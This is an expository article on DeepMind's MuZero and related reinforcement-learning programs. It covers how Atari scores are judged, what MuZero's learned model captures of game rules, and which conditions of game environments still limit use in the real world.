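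In Phoenix, a shooting game, the program with 50 simulations hid at the left edge of the screen, out of the enemy boss's range. It survived longer than the variant with two simulations but scored less than a fifth as many points, because it never beat the boss. But DeepMind's version of MuZero, with a larger network and far more training, scored 955,138 points, compared with 3,837 for the program that hid.

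### What "superhuman" means in Atari

The Atari comparison uses a much weaker standard than the matches against AlphaZero. In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) describe the usual human baseline as a beginner's. They collected world records for 58 Atari games and converted them to human-normalised scores. The median record was about 4,400% and the mean about 99,300%. MuZero's median of 2,041%, published a few months later, is less than half the median record.

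The record holders had an advantage, though, because they often played for several hours, while researchers usually stop a program after 30 minutes. In an easy game such as Atlantis, a good program never dies, so its score depends mostly on how long it is allowed to play. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend removing the time limit and ending an episode only when the player has gone five minutes without a reward. They retrained Rainbow under stricter rules and scored it on a scale where random play is 0% and the record is 100%. Its median score was 2.6% after 30 minutes of play and 2.8% without a limit, so the time limit was not the main reason Rainbow fell so far short of the records.

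The human tester's reference score can change considerably with the starting position. Schrittwieser and colleagues repeated their evaluation from positions that human experts had reached in play. In Ms. Pac-Man, MuZero's points fell by only 5%, but its human-normalised score fell from 3,659% to 1,518%, mostly because the human reference score more than doubled, to 15,375 points.

The choice of baseline can also change which program ranks higher. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) compared MuZero with GDI-H3, a later model-free program. MuZero had a much higher median relative to the human tester, but GDI-H3 had a higher median relative to the world records. A program can also raise its average by scoring more in games where it is already far ahead, without improving in the games it plays badly. Agent57, another DeepMind program, beat the tester in all 57 games,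 while MuZero failed to do so in six. MuZero still had the higher mean and median.

In the argument from games, MuZero's board game results directly support premise 1, which is about surpassing the best human players. The Atari scores show that MuZero, learning from the screen, beat an ordinary tester in 51 games. This is impressive evidence of generality, but it does not establish that MuZero played those games better than the best people.

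### Later programs

Fan, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) beat MuZero's Atari record in *Learnable Behavior Control*. Their program reached a mean score of 10,078%, about twice MuZero's, with one billion frames per game instead of 20 billion. It also beat 24 human world records. The program trains several policies at once and blends them in different ways to vary its behaviour, while a separate learning process finds which blends work best. It is model-free, so a high Atari score requires neither known rules nor a learned substitute for them.

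*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) presented the third version of Dreamer, a program that also uses a learned model. Dreamer outperformed MuZero on the 57 Atari games with a limit of 200 million frames, and each Dreamer agent trained on a single graphics processor. Hafner and colleagues used the same settings for more than 150 tasks, including simulated robots and three-dimensional mazes.

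Dreamer makes nearly the opposite choices from MuZero. It trains its policy in advance on imagined sequences of up to 16 steps and does not search before acting. Its model also learns to reconstruct the screen, which MuZero's designers considered a waste of capacity. In experiments on 14 tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that Dreamer's performance depended mostly on this reconstruction and less on learning to predict rewards and values. None of their tests involved chess, Go or shogi, so they do not show that a program without search could match MuZero at those games.

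Dreamer was also the first program to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* without human examples or a planned series of easier tasks. Diamonds lie deep underground, and a player has to make a series of tools to reach them. The environment gave Dreamer a point for each of twelve items along the way, from the first log to the diamond.

Later in 2025, a DeepMind team that included Silver automated part of the design of the learning algorithm. People wrote the formula for MuZero's loss. In *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the team replaced such formulas with a second neural network, which determines how an agent should adjust its policy and predictions after each experience. They trained many agents in different games and repeatedly adjusted the second network to make the agents perform better.

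The resulting rule, DiscoRL, matched or outperformed the best existing algorithms on several benchmarks. One version came from training on the 57 Atari games, so its scores on them are weak evidence that it works elsewhere. The same rule also worked in sets of games that weren't used to discover it and had different screens and controls, which is stronger evidence. The second network could produce new predictions for an agent to make and new ways to learn from them, but the rewards still came from the games.

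## What the learned model knows about the game

MuZero's results show that its learned model is useful, but a model can be useful without containing the rules. Someone who knows the rules of chess can recognise an illegal move and say what follows from any legal one, however bad. MuZero's training requires neither ability, because it tests only the predicted rewards, values and policies. Mathematical analysis can partly determine which mistakes such a model can make without harm, but experiments are needed to find out which mistakes MuZero's model makes.

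### Models that get the values right

A model has *value equivalence* if it gives the same answers as the real environment in the calculations that planning relies on, whatever else it gets wrong. Schrittwieser and colleagues already used the term in the MuZero paper, and Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave it a formal definition. The basic calculation looks one step ahead:

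T[v](s) = average of r + γ·v(s′)

Here v is a function that assigns a number to every state, r is the reward for the next action, and s′ is the state that follows. The average covers the actions that a given policy might choose and the states that might result. T is called the Bellman operator. A model has its own version, T̃, which uses predicted rewards and predicted next states. Given a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, the model is value equivalent to the environment if

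T̃[v] = T[v] for every policy in Π and every function v in V

Each pair of a policy and a function is a test the model must pass. Adding tests can only shrink the set of models that pass, and only an exact description of the environment passes every possible test.

In *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues studied a looser requirement. A model is properly value equivalent if it gives every state the correct long-run value under each policy in a set Π. Many different models can meet this requirement, even when Π contains every possible policy.

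A simplified version of an example from their proofs shows why. Imagine a game with two rooms, A and B, and a single button. In the first version of the game, pressing the button moves the player to the other room, which pays 3 points on leaving A and nothing on leaving B. In the second version, the player never changes rooms, and each press pays 2 points in A and 1 point in B. With a discount of 0.5, the values are:

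| Room | Value if the player alternates | Value if the player stays |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 | 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 |
| B | 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 |

The two games have different dynamics and rewards, but a model that assigns a value of 4 to A and 2 to B is correct about both. Someone who saw only those values could not tell whether the button moves the player.

The 2020 definition can distinguish the two games if it uses a different function. If v is 0 in both rooms, looking one step ahead from A gives 3 points in the first game and 2 in the second. MuZero's training would also distinguish them, because it checks the value after each of five imagined steps. After one press from A in the first game, the correct value is 2, but a model in which the player does not move predicts 4. Training would not correct the model's errors about things that affect neither rewards nor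 the choice of action, such as the colour of the walls.

Errors of this kind can be harmless. Grimm and colleagues proved that if a model gives the right values for every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in the same state), then the best policy in the model is also the best in the real environment. Such a model can still be wrong about which moves are possible. Grimm and colleagues trained one on a maze of four rooms, and the paths it generated often cut diagonally from square to square, which the real maze does not allow. The errors balanced out, so each policy still had the correct value.

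MuZero's training does not guarantee this condition. Grimm and colleagues analysed a simplified version of its loss and could connect it only to the values of the policy the agent is currently following. If the agent has never tried the best policy, the model may undervalue it, and planning may fail to find it. As a partial remedy, they saved earlier policies during training and had the model predict the values of those too. In runs of 500 million frames, this improved the median score on the 57 Atari games by a small but significant amount.

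### Accuracy away from the agent's own play

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested whether the model can evaluate play that differs from the agent's own. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the player pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, and 30 on a version of Lunar Lander with no random events. They also trained 20 on Breakout, the Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball into a wall of bricks.

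To test a model, they chose a state and a sequence of actions, then compared the rewards that the model predicted with the rewards that the real game would give:

error = |(r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + …) − (r̃₁ + γ·r̃₂ + γ²·r̃₃ + …)|

The real rewards are r and the predicted rewards are r̃. Comparing them measures what the dynamics function has learned, without help from the value network.

He and colleagues found that the model's predictions were almost perfect one or two steps ahead for actions the agent itself would choose. The error grew steadily with the number of steps, even though they tested no further ahead than the five or ten steps used in training. By this measure, MuZero's model is not fully value equivalent even for the policy that generated its training data.

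The errors were larger for action sequences that the agent was less likely to take. He and colleagues found this in Cart Pole by checking all 256 possible sequences of eight pushes, and they found the same pattern in four-step sequences in the other two games. The pattern seemed to become clearer as training went on, possibly because a trained agent varies its actions less and so collects little data about the alternatives.

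This matters for improvement because a better policy will often take actions that the current one avoids. He and colleagues used models saved at one stage of a training run to evaluate policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the better policies that came later. If an early model cannot identify good play, deeper search with that model will not find it. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for different policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

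He et al. then examined the search by replacing the value network's estimates with random play inside the model, so that good results would have to come from the model's own predictions. They ran the search both with MuZero's policy as a guide and with equal prior probabilities for all actions. Without the policy, search in the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

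Unguided search did much better in Cart Pole when it used the true simulator instead of the learned model. In both Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, removing the policy's guidance hurt search less with the simulator than with the learned model, and more simulations quickly made up the difference. Breakout is less clear, because removing the guidance there did not hurt search more with the learned model than with the simulator.

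This test was deliberately harsh. In Lunar Lander, the random play could continue for 128 steps, although the model had been trained to predict only ten, and MuZero never relies on random play in normal use. With the value network restored, MuZero's search clearly outperformed its policy network alone in all three games. The experiment therefore does not show that the model is useless for planning, only that its predictions cannot support a search on their own, whereas the rules of a game can.

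The policy network therefore not only saves time by directing the search to promising moves, as in AlphaZero, but also directs it to moves for which MuZero's model makes reliable predictions. Jinke He and colleagues checked this in Cart Pole and found that the model's errors were smaller along the lines the search explored when the policy guided it.

### Turning hidden states back into boards and screens

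Reward errors measure how wrong a model is but don't show what it represents. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) compared two hidden states for the same moment in a game. The representation function computes one from the real observation, and the dynamics function computes the other from an earlier hidden state and the actions taken since. The two could diverge, which the researchers thought might make planning unstable.

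In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained a decoder network alongside MuZero to reconstruct the board or screen from a hidden state. They used two board games, 9×9 Go and Gomoku, in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins, and three video games, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man and Pong.

In Go and Gomoku, the decoder recovered the stones almost perfectly when the network had just seen the board. The decoded boards were still good after five or ten imagined moves but blurry after twenty. Guei and colleagues also had the model imagine entire games from the opening position, giving it only the moves. The decoded boards had several mistakes by the end but still followed the course of the real games. The model had therefore learned a good deal about how a move changes the board.

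The Atari pictures were worse from the start. The outlines of the screen were usually right, but the ball was missing in Breakout and the ghosts were blurred in Ms. Pac-Man. Small moving objects became even harder to make out over imagined steps, and the pictures deteriorated sharply beyond the five steps used in training. Losing track of the ball in Breakout is more serious than the blurring of the score digits, which should do little harm because points already scored rarely affect later points.

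The decoder was also less accurate on less familiar positions from early in training, when the agents played badly. In Go and Gomoku, it produced blurry stones in the wrong places. The rules of Go apply equally to strong and weak play, so a model that contained all of them should not do worse on weak play.

The decoder's pictures may overstate how much ordinary MuZero models represent. Guei and colleagues trained the decoder together with the rest of the network, which pushed the hidden state to keep details that MuZero might otherwise discard. For the Atari games, they also added a loss that pulled the two kinds of hidden state together. The decoder had no consistent effect on playing strength, so it probably did not change how the models plan. Even so, the pictures show what a MuZero model can represent when it is trained to keep such details. The networks were also much smaller than DeepMind's.

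### Illegal moves and games that never end

In Gomoku, a player may not place a stone on an occupied point, and the game ends when someone has five in a row. Guei and colleagues decoded the states in one of MuZero's Gomoku searches and found violations of both rules.

In one branch, the search placed a stone on an occupied point. In another, Black completed five in a row, but play continued and White completed five as well. The decoded boards for these impossible positions were blurry. The search often continued past the end of the game when the real game was within about five moves of finishing, especially with many simulations, because few other moves were left to explore.

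These mistakes had little effect. After White's late five in a row, the predicted value still indicated a win for Black. To see how long this lasted, Guei and colleagues ran the model for another 100 moves past the end of each of 500 games. The values stayed accurate for about ten moves, roughly twice the five steps the network was trained on. Schrittwieser and colleagues had aimed for this result by training the network to treat a finished game as a state that no action can change.

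The model has learned that once Black has won, nothing that happens soon afterwards will change the result. It has not learned that play must stop, but for choosing a move, what it has learned works nearly as well as the actual rule.

### How averaging limits the damage

If predictions get worse with every imagined step, one might expect a long search to play badly. Guei and colleagues explain why it often does not. The search judges an action by the average of all the values found below it, so what matters is the average error:

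average value = μ + (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) / n

Here μ is the true value of the action and each δ is the error in one estimate. Suppose the true value is 0.3 and five simulations return 0.6, 0.1, 0.5, 0 and 0.4. These estimates are wrong by 0.22 on average. But their mean is 0.32, which is wrong by only 0.02 because the overestimates and underestimates nearly cancel.

To test this, Guei and colleagues averaged values over imagined lines of 1, 15 and 30 steps. In Go, these are the typical depths of searches with 1, 400 and more than 10,000 simulations. The error in a single value grew with the number of imagined steps, but the averages over 15 and 30 steps were much more accurate.

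The results were less favourable in the other games. In Gomoku the error levelled off at about 0.2, on a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is −1. In Pong averaging made no difference, which suggests that the errors were mostly in the same direction. The Pong errors stayed within a limited range, though, and an agent can still choose well if it overrates all its options by about the same amount.

With perfect value estimates, a standard form of Monte Carlo tree search becomes certain to find the best action as the number of simulations grows. Guei and colleagues point out that this remains true with imperfect estimates if the average error shrinks to zero. They observed the average error shrinking in Go, but nothing in MuZero's training ensures this, and the results from Pong show that it does not always happen.

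The effect of adding simulations in each game fits this account. Guei and colleagues varied the number of simulations and measured performance relative to that with 400. More simulations made the agents stronger in Go and Gomoku but had no effect in Pong, where the agents already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, performance fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

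Guei and colleagues suspect that accumulated errors were responsible. If the model loses track of the ball in Breakout, every later state on that line contains the error, and averaging cannot remove an error that all the estimates share. Larger searches also reach more of the unusual actions for which He and colleagues found the model least reliable. Because the search favors actions with high estimated values, it also tends to revisit actions that the model overrates.

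### How much planning contributes

If the model is this limited, planning might contribute little to MuZero's strength. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues at DeepMind investigated this in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) by removing search from different parts of the system. They used eight tasks: 9×9 Go, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Ms. Pac-Man, its simplified version Minipacman, the Atari game Hero, and control of three simulated bodies.

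MuZero uses search to produce targets for the policy, to choose actions during training, and to choose actions in the final test. The table gives median scores across the tasks, scaled so that an untrained network is at 0% and full MuZero is at 100%.

| Where the agent used full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, with one step of lookahead for the training targets | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
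| Actions during training only | 66.7% |
| Targets and actions during training | 90.3% |
| Targets, actions during training and the final test | 100% |

Search therefore helped mostly during training, when it gave the policy better moves to imitate and led the agent into more informative situations. After training, the policy network could usually play nearly as well without search. The main exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a task in which the agent has to swing a two-part pendulum upright.

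The search did not need to be deep, either. When Hamrick and colleagues limited it to two steps during training, most agents learned about as well as before, and even those in Go and Sokoban played reasonably well. A two-step search doesn't require a very accurate model, because errors have little chance to accumulate.

They also gave trained agents the true simulator for the final test, which improved the median score across the tasks by only about two percentage points. Ms. Pac-Man was an exception. Its score more than doubled at 625 simulations, but the simulator contains information a player cannot see, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible. So in most of these tasks, errors in the learned model did not limit the trained agent's score much.

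The value network was partly to blame. In another test, Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's search with one that tries every action in order and ignores the policy, and performance collapsed even with the true simulator. The simulator makes no mistakes about what follows an action, so the fault had to lie in the values that the network gave to unfamiliar positions. A study by He and colleagues took the value network out of the search and found that the learned dynamics were also unreliable for unfamiliar actions. Both the value network and the learned dynamics therefore depend on the policy to keep the search to familiar positions and actions.

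The Minipacman experiment by Hamrick and colleagues resembles the case of Stein's robot in an unfamiliar building. They trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them in new ones. The rules were the same in every maze, so an agent that had learned them in a general form should have been able to plan in a new one. Search with the learned model helped only very slightly, and beyond 125 simulations it made the agents worse. Search with the true simulator helped more, but the agents still scored far below what they could have reached by training on the new mazes, because accurate dynamics were not enough when the policy and values did not suit the maze.

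### Does the model amount to the rules?

These findings may mean that the model encodes the rules, but only for situations close to those that arise in the agent's own play. Alternatively, the model may contain little that could be called rules and mainly help the network represent values and policies.

He and colleagues lean toward the second interpretation, though they call it speculation. On this view, training the network to predict values and policies several steps ahead forces it to organise information in a way that also improves its judgment of the present position. Applying the dynamics function repeatedly also gives the network more layers of computation. MuZero would then resemble programs whose networks are structured like a search but learn from rewards alone, and whose internal steps need not correspond to real events.

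The two interpretations imply different results when a trained agent searches for longer. If the model mainly improves the network's judgment, extra search should add little, because the policy network already benefits from that judgment. If the model predicts the consequences of moves, extra search should find good moves that the policy network missed.

In Go, extra search clearly helps. DeepMind's MuZero kept pace with AlphaZero, which used the actual rules, in searches up to a hundred times longer than those in training. That would be very unlikely if MuZero's model were wrong about the consequences of the moves that mattered. Guei and colleagues' small networks also played better with more search, and the boards decoded from them followed whole games. The evidence therefore suggests that in Go the model has learned how the game works in the positions that competent players reach. The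 results from He and colleagues do not contradict this, because their study included no board games.

For Atari and the control tasks, the second interpretation fits better. Long searches helped little or hurt performance, most agents didn't need search after training, and the decoded screens were missing objects that determine what happens next. The model still improved learning in these tasks, but accurate predictions over a few steps could be enough for that.

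MuZero does not have the equivalent of a rulebook in either case. AlphaZero's simulator is right even about positions that nobody has ever played, while MuZero's model becomes unreliable when play moves away from its experience. The closed-rules objection is weaker here because MuZero needed accurate dynamics only near good play, together with a policy that kept its search there. The objection still partly applies because an agent in a new maze or building may have neither.

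Unlike the rules of play, the model also depends on the scoring. If the scoring of chess were reversed, the pieces would still move the same way, but MuZero's model might be of little use. In training, the model learned whatever helped to predict results and good moves under the old scoring, and it learned this from positions that players sought because of that scoring.

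## What the training environment still supplies

MuZero searches without the rules of the game, but its training still depends on them, because every game it learns from runs in an ordinary game program that applies the true rules to every move. Anyone hoping to use MuZero outside games therefore needs to know what that program supplies and how much of it the real world would also supply.

### What the game program does

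*Pseudocode for Stochastic MuZero*, posted by the GitHub user Mononofu (2022), is pseudocode that DeepMind released for a later version of MuZero. According to a comment in the code, the environment "Implements the rules of the environment". Its six functions return the observation, list the legal actions, carry out an action, and report the reward, whether the game is over and whose turn it is.

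At each move of a training game of chess, the game program provides the current position and a list of legal moves. MuZero removes every illegal move from the policy at the root and rescales the rest. If the network gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% and the third is illegal, the first two become 62.5% and 37.5%. After the search, the game program carries out the chosen move, checks for mate or a draw, and returns the reward. When the game ends, another starts from the opening position.

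The environment supplies MuZero with a complete list of legal moves, so it never plays an illegal one. Few tasks outside games come with such a list, and learning by trial which actions are bad can do damage.

People also wrote one rule, the turn order, into the search itself. At imagined positions, the pseudocode determines whose turn it is from the moves so far. Players alternate in backgammon, while the same player always moves in 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle. In two-player games, the backup uses the turn order to reverse the sign of values.

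The designers' knowledge of each game also shaped what the network receives. Schrittwieser and colleagues encode each chess move for the dynamics function as eight board-sized grids. One marks the square that the piece leaves, two describe where it lands, and five show whether a pawn promotes and to what. Shogi needs eleven grids, partly because players can return captured pieces to the board. In Atari, MuZero chooses an action every fourth frame and repeats it in between. Knowledge of the draw rules also led the designers to extend the chess input from AlphaZero's eight past positions to a hundred.

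### Practising takes less than planning

The game program has to do all this for 20 billion frames of each Atari game. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) puts AlphaZero's training at 21 million games. A professional playing five games a day would need about 11,500 years to play that many.

Still, MuZero needs less from its environment for practice than AlphaZero needed for search. AlphaZero looked ahead by trying a move, returning to the earlier position and trying another, hundreds of times before each real move. MuZero can practise in an environment that only runs forward and restarts at the end of each game. The physical world also runs forward and follows its own laws, so nobody would have to write those laws down for a robot that ran MuZero. But the robot would lack the list of legal actions, the fresh starts and the speed that a simulated game provides.

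DeepMind's experiments could not show how much the other conditions matter, because every game had a fast and exact simulator. The search could have used the same program that ran the practice games. Evidence on those conditions has to come from MuZero's successors and related programs, which work without some of this help.

### Chance

The original MuZero predicts one outcome for each action, which suits the three board games and the standard Atari simulator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, still describes standard MuZero as strongest in deterministic or nearly deterministic settings.

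A little randomness in the simulator does not hurt MuZero's performance much. In *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021) made the Atari simulator ignore the chosen action 25% of the time and repeat the previous one. With 200 million frames per game, MuZero's median human-normalised score fell from 742% to 693%, and its mean did not change.

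More chance in a game can mislead the search. Suppose a player can either take 0.6 points or draw a card. After seeing the card, the player can pass for 0 points or claim it, which earns 1 point if it is red and loses 1 if it is black. A good player claims only red cards, so drawing is worth 0.5 points on average and taking the 0.6 is better. But every claim in that player's games follows a red card, so a model that predicts from actions alone learns that drawing and then claiming earns 1 point. The search favours that sequence, so it values drawing at nearly 1 point and chooses it over the 0.6.

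*Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) analyses this error and finds that MuZero still performed surprisingly well in random environments, partly because the policy can steer the search away from the misleading branch. If the policy gives drawing a low probability, the search may hardly explore what follows.

Antonoglou, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2022) addressed this problem in *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model*. Their program, Stochastic MuZero, splits each imagined step in two. The first part predicts the *afterstate*, which in backgammon is the board after a player has moved but before the next roll of the dice. The second part adds a chance outcome and predicts the resulting state. The search picks actions as before, but at an afterstate it samples an outcome using probabilities the model has learned. In the card game, it would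 sample red half the time and black half the time, choose separately in each case, and value drawing at 0.5.

The model receives no list of possible outcomes. During training, another network assigns one of 32 codes to what happened next, and the model learns how likely each code is. Schrittwieser's blog post about the program, also titled *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (2022), reports that the model learned 21 outcomes in backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice, and only one in Go.

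Stochastic MuZero played Go as well as MuZero and beat the Grandmaster setting of GNU Backgammon. That setting examines several million positions per move, while DeepMind's pseudocode gives Stochastic MuZero 1,600 simulations. In 2048 it was far stronger than ordinary MuZero. The blog post ranks it above the best earlier 2048 programs, which had the simulator, while *On Reinforcement Learning for the Game of 2048* (2022) calls its average of about 510,000 points comparable to the scores of other learning programs. By either account, having to learn the odds did little to weaken its play.

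Chance is easy to represent in both games, though, because 32 codes are enough for every possible roll or new tile. A list that short could not cover everything that might happen next on a busy street.

### Large and continuous action spaces

MuZero's search assigns a probability to every available action. That works for 18 joystick actions but not for a robot, whose joints can turn by any amount. Dividing each movement into a few settings soon becomes impractical, because a simulated humanoid with 21 controls and five settings for each would have about 480 trillion possible actions.

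Sampled MuZero, introduced by Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2021) in *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces*, searches only a small number of actions drawn from the policy at each state. It has to adjust the prior that guides the search, because high-probability actions are already more likely to be sampled, and using their full probability again would count it twice. In the simplest version, an action's prior is its share of the draws, so a move drawn 12 times out of 20 gets 0.6. With continuous actions, no two draws are the same, so each of the 20 gets 0.05, and the policy influences the search only through which actions are sampled.

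Considering only a sample of the possible actions weakened performance surprisingly little. A Go player has up to 362 options, and a version that considered 50 at a time played nearly as well as the full search. In Ms. Pac-Man, sampling three of the 18 actions was nearly enough to match the full search, but sampling two was not. Sampled MuZero also learned to make the 21-control humanoid run. With a more detailed 56-control body, it beat earlier published results after less than a tenth of the practice.

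*Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) extends the method by combining sampled actions with a search that starts from several candidates and repeatedly drops the weaker half. The search reliably improves on the policy only if the value estimates are good, so it shares the weakness that Hamrick and colleagues found in MuZero.

### Hidden information, delays and noise

A chess player sees the whole position, but a single Atari screen does not show which way a ball is moving, so MuZero takes the last 32 screens as input. Poker is harder because an opponent's cards stay hidden and each bet gives the opponent clues about the player's own. Schrittwieser and colleagues wrote in a footnote to the MuZero paper that their method does not directly address such games.

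Stochastic MuZero's chance outcomes can partly handle hidden information, since a hidden card is much like a dice roll to the player. *Vector Quantized Models for Planning* (Ozair, Li and colleagues, 2021) takes a similar approach to environments that the agent can only partly observe. But treating an opponent's hand as a chance outcome leaves out bluffing. DeepMind's pseudocode includes settings, but no results, for Leduc poker, a six-card version of the game. For Leduc, the program needs an extra network that tracks the average of its own past play.

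Hubert and colleagues tested Sampled MuZero on simulated control tasks designed to reproduce problems that engineers meet in real systems, including delays, missing information and noise. They added a memory to the network to help it deal with the missing information. A perfect score is about 1,000.

| Task | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 861 | 517 | 245 |
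| Two-legged walker | 960 | 449 | 71 |
| Four-legged walker | 987 | 946 | 348 |
| Humanoid | 289 | 109 | 1 |

At the easy and medium levels, Sampled MuZero beat the three programs it was compared with on every task. At the hard level, it led on only two of the four tasks, and none of the programs could control the humanoid at all. The levels combine several difficulties, so the scores do not show how much of the drop came from hidden information. The results still show that a method can handle a complicated body in a clean simulation and fail when the same kind of body has slow and unreliable sensors.

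### Two hours of practice

EfficientZero, which Ye and colleagues built on MuZero, learned each of 26 Atari games from 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play. That is one fifty-thousandth of what MuZero used. Its median human-normalised score was 109% and its mean 194%, while the researchers' own version of MuZero reached a median of 23% with the same amount of play. The human testers had also practised for about two hours.

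EfficientZero improved on MuZero through three changes. The most important was to train the dynamics function on more than rewards, values and policies, by also comparing each predicted state with the hidden state that the network computes from the real next screen. This comparison provides hundreds of numbers as feedback at each step. Without it, the median score fell to 34%.

The second change is that EfficientZero predicts the total reward over the next few steps instead of the reward at each one. In Pong, for example, it is easy to predict that a player who stands still will soon miss the ball, but hard to predict on which frame. Without this change, the median was 55%. The third change corrects for old games in which the agent played differently, and removing it lowered the median to 84%.

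Ye and colleagues also trained a decoder to turn imagined states back into screens. The decoder could recover the basic picture from EfficientZero's states, but not from those of a version trained without the comparison. So EfficientZero needed far less practice partly because it learned more about what the game looks like, which MuZero's designers had chosen to ignore.

EfficientZero beat the human tester in 14 of the 26 games. It scored 414 points to the tester's 30 in Breakout, but only 97 to the tester's nearly 70,000 in the detective game Private Eye. The essay *EfficientZero* notes that the set leaves out games such as Montezuma's Revenge, in which even the first reward is hard to find.

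Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues measured the effect of practice across all 57 games by varying how often MuZero searched old games again, while keeping total computation the same. The median score was 1,332% with two billion frames, 1,006% with 200 million and 127% with 20 million. The first tenfold cut in practice lowered the score by about a quarter and the second removed most of the rest, so searching old games again can replace a good deal of new experience, but only up to a point.

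### Learning from recordings

If practice is too dangerous or slow, an agent might learn from records of what others did. The same paper introduced MuZero Unplugged, which never acts during training and runs all its searches on recorded games. For each of 46 Atari games, it learned from 200 million frames played by DQN, an older DeepMind program. It matched or beat DQN in 44. On the scale used for this test, its median score was 265%, compared with 54% for the same network trained only to imitate DQN's actions. Even mediocre play contains some good moves, and a search can combine moves that never occurred in the same game.

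MuZero Unplugged is less dependable when the recordings cover little of the game. With 2 million frames of Pong, it lost by an average of 16 points, while with 20 million it won by about the same margin. A rival program won by 19 points with the smaller set. A live agent that overrates an action will try it and see the result, but an agent that learns only from recordings may never get that correction, because the recordings may not include the action.

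*Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model* (2022) replaced the tree search with a single step of lookahead. This method scored 43% higher than MuZero Unplugged on the Atari recordings, and it took about an hour to reach a level that MuZero Unplugged had taken nearly 18 hours to reach. In a shorter search, the model's errors about unfamiliar actions have fewer chances to affect the result.

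Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, applied the idea to *Minecraft*. Their program, Dreamer 4, first learned to predict video from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It then learned to choose actions by practising inside its own predictions, starting each sequence from a moment in the recordings. Dreamer 4 is not a version of MuZero and does not use tree search.

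Dreamer 4 was the first program to find diamonds in *Minecraft* without playing the game during training. In 1,000 hour-long test games, it found diamonds in 0.7% and made an iron pickaxe, one of the last steps before diamonds, in 29%. Experienced players need about 20 minutes to find a diamond. An earlier Dreamer trained by playing the game, and according to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every agent in that experiment found diamonds within 100 million steps. Dreamer 4 also had help from people beyond the recordings. Labels in the data marked when players completed each of 20 tasks, and during the tests the agent took its next task from a fixed list.

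Its model of the game is more impressive than its diamond count. Hafner and colleagues asked a person to carry out 16 tasks inside the model's predictions, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person completed 14, compared with five in the best earlier *Minecraft* model. This is a harder test than MuZero's model faced, because the person played differently from the agent. The model's predictions still don't account for anything that happened more than about ten seconds ago, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change by themselves.

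The model learned most of this from video. With the players' keyboard and mouse actions for only 100 hours of it, the model predicted the effects of actions almost as well as it did with the actions for all 2,541. This matters outside games, where video is plentiful but records of the actions behind it are rare.

### Starting again

In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026), Il-Seok Oh describes the standard training procedure for reinforcement learning, which begins by resetting the environment. A chess program can easily return to the opening position, but when a robot knocks over a glass, somebody has to clean up. Hafner and colleagues list resetting the scene, safety and the need to provide rewards in real time among the reasons why partly trained agents are hard to use on physical robots.

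A learned model reduces the need to reset the real environment, because an agent can restart a simulated attempt as often as needed. Dreamer 4 needed no resets while it learned. But its test games all began in a new world with an empty inventory, and the Atari and control tests also consisted of separate attempts. None of these experiments tested an agent whose earlier mistakes could affect it indefinitely.

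Hafner and colleagues also trained Dreamer 4's model on recordings of a robot. People could then steer the model's simulated robot to pick up objects or turn over a bowl. This suggests that the method can learn some real physics, but the agent did not control a physical robot in this experiment.

### How much of the objection remains

The closed-rules objection combines several conditions that games meet and the world may not. Leaving reward aside, they have fared differently:

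| Condition | Status | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A simulator for planning | Removed | MuZero matched AlphaZero with a learned model |
| A simulator for practice | Weakened | MuZero Unplugged and Dreamer 4 learned from recordings, with weaker results when these covered too little |
| No chance | Removed for dice and similar events | Stochastic MuZero beat a leading backgammon program |
| Full observation | Weakened | Memory helps, but scores collapsed on the hardest control tasks |
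| A short list of actions | Removed in simulation | Sampled MuZero controlled a body with 56 controls |
| Resets | Left standing | Every test consisted of separate attempts |
| Cheap repetition | Weakened | EfficientZero passed the median human score after two hours per game |

Stein's original objection was mainly about the first row, and that part has been answered, since an agent can plan well without being given the rules. The remaining problem is mostly getting experience, because the real world is slow and cannot be reset, and a mistake there can do harm before the agent has learned from it.

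Different programs met different conditions, so the table also makes the progress look more complete than it is. EfficientZero learned quickly, but in games with a handful of buttons. Stochastic MuZero handled dice, but its settings specify 1,000 machines for generating games. The control tasks with delays and noise came closest to removing several conditions at once, and scores fell furthest on those tasks.

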